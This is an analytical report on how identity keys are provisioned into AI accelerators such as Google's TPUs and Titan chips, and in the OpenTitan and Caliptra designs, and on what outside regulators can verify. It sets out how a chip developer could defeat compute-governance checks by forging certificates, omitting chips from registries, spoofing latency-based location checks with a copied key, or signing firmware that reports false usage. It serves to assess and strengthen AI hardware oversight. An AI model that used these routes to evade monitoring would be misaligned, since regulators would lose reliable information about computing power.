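# Who installs the identity keys in a company's own AI chips, and what outsiders can trust as a result

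## How an AI chip gets its identity key

An identity key is a secret number, different in every chip, that the chip uses to sign statements about itself. Companies that run data centers use the signatures to check that a machine is genuine and runs the software they put there. Researchers in AI governance have proposed a further use for signatures from AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models. A government, an auditor or a rival company could rely on the signatures to learn where a chip is or how much computation it has done. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes both uses.

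Such a signature can be trusted only if the key behind it is secret. *Provisioning* means giving a chip its secret key and a certificate during or soon after manufacture. Large cloud companies now design their own AI chips and pay contractors to make them, so several firms handle a chip before it has an identity. The firm that designed the chip, the *developer*, often runs it too. When it does, any report the chip signs describes the developer's own conduct, so the *verifier*, the outside party deciding whether to believe the report, has to ask who could have tampered with the key.

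### From design to data center

Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) are a good example because trade reporting covers most of their supply chain. The eighth generation has four systems built from two chips. In April 2026, Google announced TPU 8t, for training models, and TPU 8i, for running them. In November it added TPU 8tx, which has the same silicon as 8t but a different host processor, and TPU 8i Max, which puts two 8i chips in one package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. All four were still "coming soon" then. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* (2026) reported that the seventh generation, Ironwood, which Broadcom designs, became generally available in April.

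Google shares the design work with Broadcom on 8t and with MediaTek on 8i, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*, and Broadcom had been the exclusive partner from 2015 until MediaTek joined. The two partners seem to have different jobs. Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* contrasts Broadcom's turnkey model, in which the supplier takes charge of the chip through to delivery, with MediaTek's arrangement, in which Google designs the compute die and MediaTek designs the input/output die. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a finished AI chip usually holds several. In an April 2026 securities filing, Broadcom describes an agreement to "develop and supply" future TPUs.

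The foundry's customer for a Google TPU may not be Google. The analyst Kuo writes in *Ming-Chi Kuo on Intel's EMIB-T packaging for Google TPU v8e (Humufish)* that TSMC would rather have MediaTek place the wafer orders for Humufish, a later TPU, even for the main compute die. This matters for keys because the firm that places the order presumably also instructs the factory and receives its data.

TSMC, a Taiwanese *foundry* (a contract chip manufacturer), makes both eighth-generation chips on its 3-nanometer process. It makes them on wafers, discs of silicon that each carry many copies of a die. The same masks pattern every copy, so the dies come out with identical circuits and no individual secret. Testers then lower fine probes onto the wafer and power up each die for the first time to find the bad ones. This test is the earliest convenient moment to write something unique into a die.

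Packaging comes next. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), joins compute dies and memory into one unit. Packaging is separate from wafer fabrication and has its own capacity limits, and Epoch AI counts the two separately in its data on AI chip components. TSMC does both fabrication and packaging for MediaTek's Google project, according to Taiwanese press accounts cited by TrendForce (2025). In other cases, a specialist *packager* assembles and tests the finished chips. Industry documents call such a firm an OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test).

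It is less certain who tests TPUs. The Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS reports that the contractor KYEC tests chips as wafers, as finished packages and as running systems. It lists Google's custom-chip program among those broadening KYEC's customer base, but does not mention the TPU. A finished chip then goes onto a circuit board, into a server and into a data center. Until recently that data center was one of Google's own, but Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, writes that customers can now put TPUs in their own buildings.

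More contractors are also joining the supply chain. MediaTek's chief executive confirmed at the end of July 2026 that its AI chip program uses an Intel packaging technology called EMIB-T, according to TrendForce's *MediaTek Advances 400G SerDes on 2nm, Targeting Google TPU v10* (2026). Intel may package more than 3 million TPUs in 2028, according to James (2026) in *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*. Liu (2026), in *Google's TPU diversification challenges MediaTek and other ASIC partners*, cites reports that Google also plans to bring in Samsung for wafers. If keys are installed at the factory, each added contractor adds another place where someone could copy them.

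### What goes into the chip

A chip stores its identity in *one-time fuses*, tiny elements that each hold one bit and that an electrical pulse changes permanently. A few hundred of them hold the *device secret*, a random value unique to that chip. Either the chip generates this value with its own random number generator, or an outside machine generates it and sends it to the chip. The two methods look the same to an observer, but in the second, the outside machine has also held the secret.

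The part of the chip that holds the secret, and on which all later checks rely, is the *root of trust*. From the device secret *U* it computes the *device key*, a pair of mathematically linked numbers:

(private key *d*, public key *P*) = KeyGen(*U*)

The same input always gives the same output, so the chip can recompute *d* each time it starts instead of storing it. The chip signs with *d*, the private key. Anyone with *P* can check the signatures but cannot feasibly compute *d* or *U* from *P*.

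Anybody with a laptop can produce a public key, so a key alone doesn't prove that it comes from a real chip. The *device certificate* is a signed statement that *P* belongs to a genuine chip, and it usually includes a serial number and a model. The *certificate authority* signs the certificate, normally with a key kept in a *hardware security module*, a tamper-resistant machine that uses keys without revealing them. A verifier who knows the authority's public key can then check the certificate of any chip the authority has certified, without needing a prior record of that chip. Somebody also keeps a *registry*, the list of chips made, with their public keys or serial numbers.

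In *attestation*, the verifier sends the chip a fresh random number *n*. The chip returns a report *R* = (*n*, *m*, *x*) and a signature on *R* made with *d*. The *measurement* *m* is a short cryptographic fingerprint of the software the chip has loaded, and *x* is whatever else the report covers, such as a counter reading. The verifier checks the signature against *P* and the certificate against the authority's public key. It must also confirm that *n* is the number it just sent, so the report can't be a replay of an earlier one; that *m* matches software it accepts; and that the registry lists the chip and nobody has revoked it.

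Google's description of its data center security (Google, 2024) lists TPUs among the processors covered by Caliptra, an openly published root-of-trust design, and states that Caliptra signs measurements with a unique attestation key protected in hardware. Google's *Titan hardware chip* describes Titan, a separate security chip on the circuit board that gives the whole machine an identity. For its Private AI Compute service, Google ties its hardened TPU platform to Titan and admits servers only after attestation succeeds. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported in November 2026 that the AMD host processor in TPU 8tx checks each accelerator's identity and security configuration before giving it direct access to protected memory. The article added that key security details remain unpublished. These appear to include where a TPU receives its secret and from whom.

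### Four powers

Control over a chip's keys consists of four powers, and each lets whoever holds it make a different false claim.

Anyone who knows the device secret can compute the private key and sign as that chip from any computer, even if the chip is turned off or no longer exists. No one can tell from the signature that the chip didn't make it, because it was made with the same private key.

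A dishonest certificate authority can invent a chip by making a key pair in ordinary software and signing a certificate that identifies it as a genuine accelerator's. If the verifier has no earlier record to compare against, the authority can also issue a second certificate under a real chip's serial number. It cannot imitate a chip whose public key the verifier already has on file.

Verifiers send challenges only to chips listed in the registry. If the registry's keeper leaves a thousand chips off the list, no verifier will challenge them, so nobody has to forge their reports. This kind of cheating requires no cryptographic skill, and it may be the most useful kind for understating total computing power.

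The report also depends on *firmware*, the low-level software that composes it before the root of trust signs it. A chip accepts only firmware with a valid signature, so whoever signs the firmware decides what a report contains. That party can make a genuine chip sign a false counter reading, even if nobody has copied the chip's secret and its certificate is honest. The measurement *m* is a partial defense, since it exposes any change from the approved version. But it helps only a verifier who knows what the approved version does, which requires access to the source code and a way to confirm that the code produces exactly that measurement.

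A developer or design partner could also build a hidden way to read out the secret into the circuit itself, which would give it the first power regardless of what happened in the factory.

### Three arrangements

Provisioning schemes differ in who holds these powers, and it helps to compare three pure types. Under *foundry-held* provisioning, the contractors that make the chip (the foundry or the packager) can know the device secrets, sign the certificates and keep the registry. Under *developer-held* provisioning, the developer signs the certificates and keeps the registry, even if the secrets are installed at the factory. Under *independent-authority* provisioning, a body that neither the developer nor its contractors control signs the certificates and keeps the registry, and the scheme prevents the developer and its contractors from learning the secrets.

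| Power | Foundry-held | Developer-held | Independent-authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the device secret | Foundry or packager | Developer, or nobody if the secret never leaves the chip | Neither developer nor contractors |
| Signing the certificate | Foundry or packager | Developer | Independent authority |
| Keeping the registry | Foundry or packager | Developer | Independent authority |
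| Signing the firmware | Developer | Developer | Developer, unless the authority must also approve it |

Real systems combine arrangements from different columns. For example, a foundry might keep production records while the developer signs certificates, or an outside auditor might watch a developer's signing ceremony without holding any key.

The last row barely changes, because the developer keeps writing firmware updates for years after the chip leaves the factory. Even if an independent authority installed every key perfectly, the developer could still decide what the chips report. This matters a good deal for reports of usage, but less for reports of location, as long as the firmware cannot access the private key.

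### A location check, worked through

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe how a server could bound a chip's position. The server stands at a known place and sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures the time *t* between sending and receiving. No signal travels faster than light, so the distance *D* to whatever produced the signature obeys

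*D* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

where *c* is about 300,000 kilometers per second and the 2 accounts for the journey out and back. A round trip of 1 millisecond puts the signer at most 150 kilometers away. In optical fiber light moves at roughly two thirds of that speed, which brings the figure down to about 100 kilometers.

A cautious verifier would use the 150-kilometer bound, because the fiber figure assumes that the operator uses fiber. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an adversary could speed up its responses with private lines or satellite links. A cautious verifier also wouldn't subtract the time the chip spends computing the signature. If it assumed that signing takes 0.4 milliseconds and subtracted that, the bound would shrink to 90 kilometers, but an operator with a faster signing machine could be as much as 60 kilometers outside it. Leaving the signing time in makes the circle larger but avoids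 this error. Slow answers matter less, because they never make a chip look closer than it is. A regulator can treat a chip that answers late as one that might be in a forbidden location.

Suppose an operator tells a regulator that a chip is 50 kilometers from the server after moving it 3,000 kilometers away. The check works well in this case, because a reply signed by the chip would take at least 20 milliseconds, and about 30 over fiber. A relay near the server does not help, because it has to forward the random number to the distant chip and wait for the signature. The operator also can't collect signatures in advance, because nobody can predict the number.

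This location check fails if the operator has a copy of the chip's private key. The operator can load the copy onto a cheap computer at the claimed site, 50 kilometers from the server, and the signed answer comes back over fiber in half a millisecond. The signature is valid, the certificate is genuine, and the timing correctly shows that the signer is within 75 kilometers, but the signer is the cheap computer, not the chip. Adding servers to triangulate the position, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest, would only locate the cheap computer more precisely. The verifier might notice if both machines sent answers signed with the same key from different places, but the operator can keep the real chip from answering. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that the method requires private keys that chip owners cannot read.

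If the owner is also the developer, even that condition is too weak. A developer that runs its own certificate authority could generate a new key on the computer near the server and certify it under the missing chip's serial number, without using the real key. The verifier would catch this only if it had already received the chip's true public key from someone the developer could not pressure.

### What a usage report contains

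O'Gara and colleagues also describe signed records of a chip's computation. The chip would carry meters that count clock cycles or some other sign of activity, and would sign the readings with its device key. Outsiders would receive the chip's public key before any measuring began. A workable report would contain the chip's identity, the firmware measurement, the verifier's random number, the period covered and the meter readings. Meters could also track arithmetic operations, transfers to memory, traffic between chips or energy use.

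A regulator would need the total computation for a whole training run, which no single chip's report contains. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A full TPU 8t "superpod" has 9,600 chips, each with a peak rate of 12.6 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. At that rate it would pass the threshold in a little under ten days, though real training runs well below peak and would take longer. The verifier has to add up all 9,600 reports. If the registry lists only 6,400 of the chips, the total comes to about 6.7 × 10²⁵, a third below the threshold, even though every signature is valid and every meter is correct.

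### Whom the designs distrust

Industrial systems for chip identity generally treat the developer as trusted and the factory as untrusted. The developer wants to know that a contractor has not copied keys, made extra chips or installed altered firmware. Google's list of attackers fits this pattern. It covers external attackers and rogue insiders with physical or logical access, and one risk it describes is malicious firmware from "a compromised manufacturer". Google does guard against its own staff, using rules that stop employees from taking certain actions alone and isolation that keeps administrators from accessing customers' work. The list does not include Google acting deliberately as a company, which makes sense because the system exists to protect Google and its customers.

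O'Gara and colleagues observe that chip security has mostly protected users from attackers, but that when an outside verifier monitors the chips, the users themselves become possible attackers. They borrow a scale of hostility whose middle level describes parties who will spend heavily to defeat a mechanism but "still want to avoid being caught doing so". A large cloud company under a reporting rule probably belongs near that level, if it cheats at all. It would also be unusually well equipped to cheat, since it designed the chip, signs its firmware, owns the building and pays the contractors.

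The same identity key can serve both customers and regulators, though they distrust different parties. A bank that rents a TPU 8tx in someone else's data center wants protection from the data center's operator, and accepts Google's word on which chips are genuine. A regulator asking about Google's own training runs can't rely on Google's word. A foundry or packager that the developer treats as a suspect is a possible witness for the regulator, because it is one of the few parties outside the developer that handled the chip before it had an identity, although it has a conflict of interest because the company under examination is its customer.

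## Google's key station for Titan chips inside a contractor's plant

Google has described step by step how it puts keys into Titan, the security chip on the circuit boards of its servers and network equipment. Titan is separate from the TPU, Google's AI chip. Titan chips get their identities in an unstaffed room inside a packager's plant. The packager provides the building, and Google controls the signatures and the registry, which makes this a nearly pure case of developer-held provisioning. Other companies also rely on Titan. Google Cloud lists it among the components that protect Apple's Private Cloud Compute when it runs on Google's servers.

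### Inside the room

The room has a camera in every corner and a badge-controlled door that should open only in an operational emergency. New Titan chips enter through an enclosure in one wall, and an automated handler takes them from there. A packager's employee who wanted to swap in counterfeit chips or clip wires onto real ones would have to get inside and would appear on camera. Google does not say who watches the footage or how long it is kept.

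Each handler contains a finished Titan chip that Google calls the *Scribe*. The handler presses the new chip onto a grid of metal contacts, called a bed of nails, and the chip powers on. The Scribe then lets the new chip's processor start and sends it the provisioning firmware.

The new chip checks the signature on this firmware before running it. The public key it uses is stored in mask ROM, a memory whose contents are part of the circuit pattern and cannot change after fabrication. An insider would therefore need the signing key to load a program that gives every chip the same secret or sends the secret out through a test contact. The foundry, which makes the chip, could in principle get around the check by putting a different public key in the ROM. Titan tests its memory, including the ROM, at every start, but a foundry that can change the ROM can probably change the test too.

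The firmware then burns a random number from the chip's own generator into the fuses. This number, the device secret, never reaches the Scribe, so someone who recorded every signal between the two chips still could not sign as the new chip. This step probably protects the most against a dishonest packager, because a copied secret is so hard to detect.

The chip derives its key pair from the secret and writes the public key into a record called the *personalization manifest*. It authenticates the manifest with a *class key* built into Titan's circuit design, so an insider can't put a laptop in the chip's place and submit an invented public key. But the class key is harder to keep secret than the device secret. The foundry has the complete layout. Chips of one design have the same circuit, so presumably they all have the same class key, and a skilled laboratory might recover it from a single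 chip.

Finally, the Scribe collects the manifest and signs it with a key unique to that Scribe, and the signed manifest goes into Google's registry. Someone who had extracted the class key would also need this signature. The signature identifies the station that handled each chip, so Google could find the suspect entries if one Scribe turned out to be compromised. When a machine joins Google's production network, Google's systems can look up its Titan's public key in the registry.

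### The Scribe's own key

A thief who had both the Scribe's signing key and the class key could register fake chips from outside the room. The Scribe therefore holds its signing key only in volatile memory, so unplugging the machine to steal it erases the key. Each time the Scribe starts, it has to fetch an encrypted copy of the key from a Google service, and Google could refuse a request from a stolen machine. Only the Scribe that a copy belongs to can decrypt it, so a thief who intercepted the copy on the network would not get the key.

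A thief might keep the Scribe running on a battery, which is presumably one reason for the cameras and for the epoxy that covers each Scribe. The epoxy has unique markings, so opening or replacing a Scribe should leave visible evidence.

Google creates the encrypted copy offline when a Scribe enters service, and registers the key in an in-person ceremony. A *k-of-n quorum* controls the process, so at least *k* of *n* authorized people must take part. Google does not publish *k* or *n*. Under a 3-of-5 rule, for example, two dishonest members could not register a rogue Scribe, and the ceremony could still take place if two members were absent.

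This protects Google against its own staff. It does much less against a decision by Google, which presumably appoints all *n* members. Putting outsiders on the quorum would not necessarily change that. If *m* of the members came from outside, Google would still have *n* − *m* of its own, and it could act alone whenever

*n* − *m* ≥ *k*

Under a 3-of-5 rule, one or two outsiders could not block anything. Only three could.

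### The certificate authority of 2017

*Titan in depth* (Savagaonkar and Porter, 2017) gives an earlier account that differs in ways that matter to outsiders. According to the paper, the manufacturing process generated unique keying material for each chip and stored it in a registry with information about the chip's origin. To get a certificate, the chip later sent a request to the Titan Certification Authority, which Google kept offline and a quorum of administrators directed. The authority checked the request against the registry before issuing the certificate.

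This design separates recording a chip from certifying it, so someone who broke into the plant might corrupt the factory's records but could not produce certificates there. In the 2025 account of provisioning, Google's systems check a Titan's public key directly against the stored manifests. The account does not mention a certificate authority, though Google may still run one.

The phrase about storing "keying material" raises the more serious question of whether Google once held a copy of every Titan chip's secret. If it did, it could have signed as any of them. The procedure described in the 2025 account rules this out, because the secret stays in the chip and the manifest carries the public key. Savagaonkar and Porter may also have meant public keys, but an outsider cannot tell which practice applied to a Titan chip made in 2018, for example.

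Both accounts tie a Titan's keys to its firmware. In simplified form,

attestation key = *F*(*U*, *H*(*f*))

where *U* is the device secret, *H*(*f*) is a fingerprint of the firmware *f*, and *F* is a one-way function. If the firmware changes, so does the key. Savagaonkar and Porter point out that Google can therefore fix a bug and issue certificates that only patched chips can use. Google also gives each firmware release a security version number, which rises when a release fixes a vulnerability and which the chip can prove to the network. A regulator could use the same feature to confirm that a chip runs an approved version. The key that signs Titan firmware is Google's, however, and sits in an offline hardware security module under another quorum.

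### What Google could still do

To convince a regulator that a nonexistent Titan chip was real, Google's staff could pick a secret on an ordinary computer, derive the key pair from it, authenticate a manifest with the class key and sign the manifest as a Scribe that the quorum had registered for the purpose. Nobody at the packager would see any of this. To hide a real chip, Google could let it go through the room normally and then delete its manifest.

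| Step | How Google could still register a false chip | Why the step does not prevent an omission |
|---|---|---|
| Unstaffed room | Create the entry somewhere else | Google can remove the entry after the chip leaves |
| Firmware check against the ROM | A chip that does not exist has nothing to check | The check adds nothing to the registry |
| Secret generated on the chip | Choose the false chip's secret in software | A hidden chip can have a perfectly good secret |
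| Manifest and class key | Use the class key, which is in Google's own circuit design | Google decides which manifests to keep |
| Scribe signature | Register an extra Scribe | A signature on one entry says nothing about missing ones |
| Quorum | Instruct the members | Deleting an entry needs no new Scribe |
| Registry | Add the entry | Google can delete entries or show outsiders a shorter list |

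The procedure does make one fraud harder for Google: copying a real chip's key. Google would have to sign leaky firmware or build a hidden way to extract the secret into the circuit, and either would leave evidence that an examiner with enough access could find. Savagaonkar and Porter present Google's in-house design of Titan's logic as a way to reduce the risk of hardware backdoors. This is a good argument for Google's customers, since it removes other firms' opportunities to add one, but a regulator examining Google would have to consider that Google itself had the best opportunity. Google would also rarely need to copy a key if it could register a new one instead.

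Numbering the entries would help against omissions, which better signatures would not stop. According to Savagaonkar and Porter, Titan can do something similar for audit logs by signing each message together with the value of a counter that only goes up. Deleting a message then leaves a gap, even if the person deleting it has full control of the machine. The Scribe is itself a Titan chip, so it could presumably number its manifests the same way, though Google does not describe it doing so. An outside party would also need a trustworthy list of Scribes, because a second, unlisted Scribe could number its own chips without leaving a gap in the first one's sequence.

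Google has good reason to keep the registry it uses day to day complete, because a machine whose Titan chip is missing from it would fail the check that lets machines into the production network. The more realistic worry is that Google could keep a second registry or give the regulator a copy with some entries removed.

### From Titan to the TPU

Titan can secure an accelerator's startup in much the same way as a server's. It sits between the processor and the memory holding the first software the processor runs, and lets the processor start only after checking that software's signature. The identity belongs to the Titan chip, so a verifier counting TPUs would have to know how many each Titan chip represents. An Ironwood circuit board carries four TPUs.

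Google began bringing TPUs into Titanium, its wider hardware security architecture, with the sixth generation, Trillium. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes the result as a hardened TPU platform on which administrators cannot open a command line. Attestation on this platform relies on "factory-provisioned keys bound to Titan". The phrase confirms that some keys are installed at a factory, but not whether each TPU has one or the Titan chip on the board attests for the TPUs around it.

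Google acknowledges that attackers can tamper with the slow connection between a separate security chip and the processor it guards. A root of trust inside the processor's own silicon is harder to attack, and Ironwood, the seventh generation, has one. Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy (2025), in *Ironwood*, a presentation to the chip conference Hot Chips, list hardware support for secure boot and for secure test and debug. Secure test and debug matters directly for provisioning because factories need test connections to find faulty chips, and an unprotected connection can be a way to read a secret out.

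Ironwood also supports an industry standard through which a host computer can authenticate a component and obtain its measurements. The component needs a private key and usually a certificate for this, so somebody has to install or generate them. Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy do not cover that step or say whether the root of trust follows Caliptra, the published design that Google names elsewhere for its TPUs.

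Google is selling TPU 8tx mainly on hardware security. The system isolates a customer's data and model weights in a secure hardware enclave and is intended for governments and regulated companies, according to Dotson (2026), in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*. The AMD host processor checks the TPU's identity, which involves a second company in the process. But the host needs a way to recognize a genuine TPU, and presumably it accepts whichever chips Google has certified.

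TechRadar reports that some customers will be able to run the 8tx in their own data centers. Google designs the chip, but someone else would operate it there, so an outsider has more reason to trust Google's word about which chips are genuine than when Google is reporting on itself.

No public account explains how TPUs get their keys. Google has not disclosed whether a TPU generates its own secret, which contractor's plant hosts the process, who signs the device certificates or who keeps the list. The Titan procedure shows that Google knows how to keep a secret from a packager, and a much weaker method for far more valuable chips would be surprising, but this is a guess. A TPU also goes through more hands than a small security chip whose logic Google designs in-house. The term "factory-provisioned" could describe either a secret written by an outside machine or one generated on the chip.

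### What an outsider can check today

Private AI Compute best shows how far outside checking of TPUs currently goes. The service lets phone features use large Gemini models that run on TPUs in Google's data centers, and Google promises that even it can't see the data. On Pixel phones, the service supports Magic Cue's suggestions and transcript summaries in the Recorder app, according to Google's *Private AI Compute*.

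To decide whether the machine at the other end is genuine, the phone relies on Google's checks of Google's own chips. The phone's software contains a public key. The matching private key stays in a Google service called Keystore, which uses it only for a server that presents a valid token. Borg Prime, the system that coordinates tasks across Google's network, issues the token after checking the server's attestation. The phone never contacts the TPU machines directly. They receive credentials only if their attestation matches what Google calls "internal reference values".

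Outsiders can check some of this. Google publishes fingerprints of the programs that the service runs, so it can't later deny having released a particular version. A phone's owner can see in the network log when the phone used the service, and anyone can read the code that sets up the encrypted connection. None of this proves which program a particular TPU is running, or that the TPU is genuine. In November 2025, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence itself in future releases. That would improve checks on the software, but the experts would still have to take Google's word for the device keys behind the evidence.

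Google also paid for an outside review, which Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) report in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*. Ten consultants from the security firm NCC Group spent 100 person-days on the system between the spring of 2025 and that November. They spent the first 21 reviewing its architecture, including the hardened TPU platform. They spent another 64 reviewing selected parts in detail, among them the encryption code, the relay that hides users' internet addresses and the log of approved software, and the last 15 on the public report.

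The published review does not cover chip provisioning, which appears in neither its scope nor its eleven findings. The consultants rated three of those findings medium and the rest lower. They worked remotely, so they did not inspect a key station in a factory, and their scope excluded the AMD-based platform that protects the ordinary servers. They assumed that the chips' identities were sound and examined what Google built on top of them. This is a normal way to limit a security review, but a regulator should not count the review as evidence about the keys.

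Even within their scope, the consultants depended on Google for access. They watched over a shared screen as a Google employee crashed a program, to confirm that it left no copy of its memory behind. Only Google, and auditors it lets into its internal systems, could verify whether parts of the service had been compromised. Anderson and colleagues also found that Google's instructions for tracing approved software did not explain how to confirm that the approval keys were the right ones. Someone who followed the instructions literally would have accepted software signed with an attacker's keys. A verifier who can check a TPU's signature but has no independent source for its public key faces the same problem.

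The consultants concluded that users have strong protection against rogue employees, and that their data remains at risk only if "Google, as a whole organization, decides" to expose it. For example, Google could have Borg Prime issue fraudulent tokens to a modified server. The consultants consider this power unavoidable because a chip must have access to the data it processes, so whoever designs the chip can build in a way to leak it. Cryptographic methods can hide data from the chip, but AI models need millions to billions of times more computation than the tasks those methods can handle.

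That argument is convincing for private data, but it applies only partly to reports about chips. A designer can build a chip that reports false readings. But issuing certificates and keeping the registry don't require access to anyone's data or running any models, so the designer has no technical need to control them. Google controls Titan's registry because it built the system for its own use.

Before a phone can use Private AI Compute, it has to prove to Google that it is genuine with a certificate that goes back to its manufacturer. Anderson and colleagues warn that an attacker with a manufacturer's signing key could create as many phone identities as they liked, but think the attack unlikely because it would take a lot of effort for little profit. A regulator that accepted TPU certificates from Google would face the same risk, except that Google would hold the signing key and have something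 to gain from misusing it.

Google did give outsiders control of one part of the service. Cloudflare and Fastly, two internet infrastructure companies, run the relays that hide a user's internet address from Google. This protection holds even if Google as a whole wants to identify the user, unless the relay company cooperates. The consultants note that such cooperation would breach the relay company's contract and damage both companies' reputations if it came out, although a court order might compel it. Titan chips are provisioned in another company's building, but that company has no comparable role in what enters the registry.

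## OpenTitan and Caliptra as published designs for untrusted factories

Google has not published how TPUs get their keys, but two open-source projects describe how a chip can get an identity in a factory its developer does not trust. OpenTitan is a public design for a small security chip of the same general kind as Titan. Caliptra is a root of trust that designers build into a larger data-center processor, and Google lists TPUs among the chips Caliptra covers. Both projects protect the developer from its contractors, but only some of those protections also help a regulator that distrusts the developer.

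### Two ways to make a secret

In OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning*, an undated document that leaves several details open, the project does not trust the foundry or the packager with device secrets or certificate-signing keys. Apart from the chip itself, it trusts one machine on the factory floor with secrets, a server called the *provisioning appliance* that is connected to a hardware security module.

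At the wafer test, testers write an identifier into each die. They can also lock the die with password-like tokens, so that anyone who steals it on the way to the packager gets a disabled chip. The packager's tester unlocks the finished chip and loads a signed program, which the chip checks against a public key in its ROM. The program then follows one of two methods.

In *injection*, the appliance makes the secret:

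1. The chip makes a key pair for the exchange and sends out the public half with its identifier.
2. The appliance checks that the message came from a real chip. It then generates the device secret and encrypts it, together with the device certificate, so that only the chip can read them.
3. The chip decrypts the package, checks that it came from an approved appliance, and stores the secret.

The packager's tester carries these messages, but the secret in them is encrypted, so the packager can't learn it by recording the traffic. The appliance, however, has held the secret unencrypted, and an outsider can't confirm that it deleted its copy. A regulator would therefore have to assume that the developer can sign as any chip it provisioned this way.

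In *self-generation*, the chip makes the secret with its own random number generator and exports only the public key. The appliance signs a certificate for that key and sends it back. As with Titan, no copy of the secret should exist outside the chip unless the developer signs a program that leaks it or designs the circuit so that it can be extracted. A dishonest developer or foundry could also build a random number generator whose output it can predict.

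Injection has practical advantages, since a hardware security module is probably a better source of random numbers than a newly made chip. But a regulator should clearly prefer self-generation, because copying a key then requires tampering that an examiner might find. To know which method the factory used, the regulator would have to examine the signed program and confirm that the chips ran it.

OpenTitan requires the manufacturer to include in each injected package a counter that only increases, presumably to stop someone from replaying an old package. An auditor with access to the packages could compare their counters with the developer's registry and notice missing entries.

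### Telling a chip from a laptop

Both methods fail if the appliance mistakes a laptop for a chip. To prevent this, the chip attaches a *message authentication code* to what it sends. This is a short tag that only someone with a shared key *K* can compute:

*tag* = MAC(*K*, public key, identifier)

The appliance recomputes the tag with its own copy of *K* and stops if the two tags differ. A dishonest packager who learned *K* could submit a public key from an ordinary computer. The appliance would return a valid certificate for that key under self-generation, or a certificate and its matching secret under injection, giving the packager the working identity of a chip that does not exist.

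OpenTitan calls the procedure that gives both sides the same *K* the *authentication function*, and leaves its details out of the public document. The document assumes that the foundry does not collude with the packager to attack the function, but adds that the project has considered some mitigations in case they do.

The reason for this assumption is probably that the attack needs both *K* and access to the appliance in the packager's plant. Before provisioning, a chip contains only its circuit pattern and whatever the wafer test wrote into it. The foundry could therefore learn the ingredients of *K*, but it has no access to the appliance. The packager has that access but lacks *K*.

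The assumption may not suit AI chips well. According to Taiwanese press reports, TSMC does both the fabrication and the packaging for MediaTek's Google project. If TSMC also ran the test at which chips get their keys, it would hold both halves and would not need to collude with anyone. A separate test contractor would restore the split, so who runs the final test matters more to a developer relying on this design than who assembles the package.

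The assumption does not help a regulator, because the developer controls the appliance and could certify a false chip without either contractor, as Google could with Titan. Under OpenTitan's factory process, the developer would not need anyone else's cooperation to do this.

### The owner's certificate

OpenTitan separates the *silicon creator*, which makes and first certifies the chip, from the *silicon owner*, which uses it. The owner can add its own certificate in the factory or after delivery. It first copies the chips' identifiers and the creator's certificates into its own registry, then loads its own keys for verifying software. The chip sends a signed request, and the owner's server checks that the signature traces back to the creator's certificate and that the chip is in the registry. The owner then signs a new certificate, and the chip installs it. From then on, attestation starts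 from the owner's certificate.

A second company can therefore vouch for a chip without helping to make it, but its certificate depends on the creator's. If the creator simulated a nonexistent chip in software and certified it, an owner who checked only over a network would certify it too. An owner who had ordered 500 chips and received 499 would at least notice that one was missing. When the creator and the owner are the same company, the owner's certificate gives outsiders no added assurance, because the same people control both signatures.

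### Caliptra's path through the factory

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra, according to *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation from CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that hosts the project. The design takes up about a quarter of a square millimeter on a modern chip, and CHIPS Alliance lists Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips among those whose makers have committed to using it.

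The main specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, describes security during manufacturing as critical but places it outside its scope, including the work at the packager. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* offers advice on the factory steps, but a company can use the Caliptra trademark without following any of it. A verifier who learns that a chip contains Caliptra therefore doesn't know how the chip got its keys.

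Each chip passes through a series of *lifecycle states*, which control how much of its interior a tester can reach. Fuses record the current state, so a chip can move forward but never back. The controller that enforces this comes from OpenTitan.

| State | What happens | What a tester can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | The chip arrives from the foundry and does nothing useful | Only the lifecycle controller |
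| Test unlocked | Testers look for faults and write the tokens that permit later steps | Almost everything |
| Test locked | The chip waits or travels between tests | Only the lifecycle controller |
| Manufacturing | The chip gets its device secret and requests a certificate | The lifecycle controller, plus a chip-level port if the designer allows it |
| Production | The chip does its normal work | Only the lifecycle controller |
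| RMA (return for repair or analysis) | Engineers examine a returned chip | Almost everything |
| Scrap | The chip erases its secrets | Only the lifecycle controller |

This order ensures that the connections testers used to inspect the circuit are shut before the chip holds a secret. An authorized engineer can reopen some of them later, but the hardware then clears the secrets and substitutes fixed debugging values. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification* sets those values to simple repeated patterns by default, so a chip in this mode can't sign with its usual identity key.

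Scrapping creates a small problem for a regulator. A chip can enter the scrap state from any other state without a token, and it can then no longer sign with its former identity. A developer could report a chip as scrapped but keep running it, and the regulator would receive no signatures from it in either case. An inspector would have to see the chip sign a final challenge and then watch it being destroyed.

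### Three sources for the device secret

Caliptra's fuses hold the device secret in scrambled form. At each cold start the circuit recovers the secret *U* from the stored value *s* with an *obfuscation key* *K*ₒ:

*U* = Unscramble(*K*ₒ, *s*)

According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Integration Specification*, the developer normally builds the obfuscation key into the circuit just before the design goes to the foundry, and has to keep the key secret. Someone who reads the fuses, or who supplied the value that went into them, still needs this key to compute *U*. The developer has the key, and the foundry might be able to extract it from the layout, although CHIPS Alliance does not discuss that possibility. A design can instead derive the key from tiny physical variations between chips, in which case the key would not be in the layout.

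The stored value can come from three sources.

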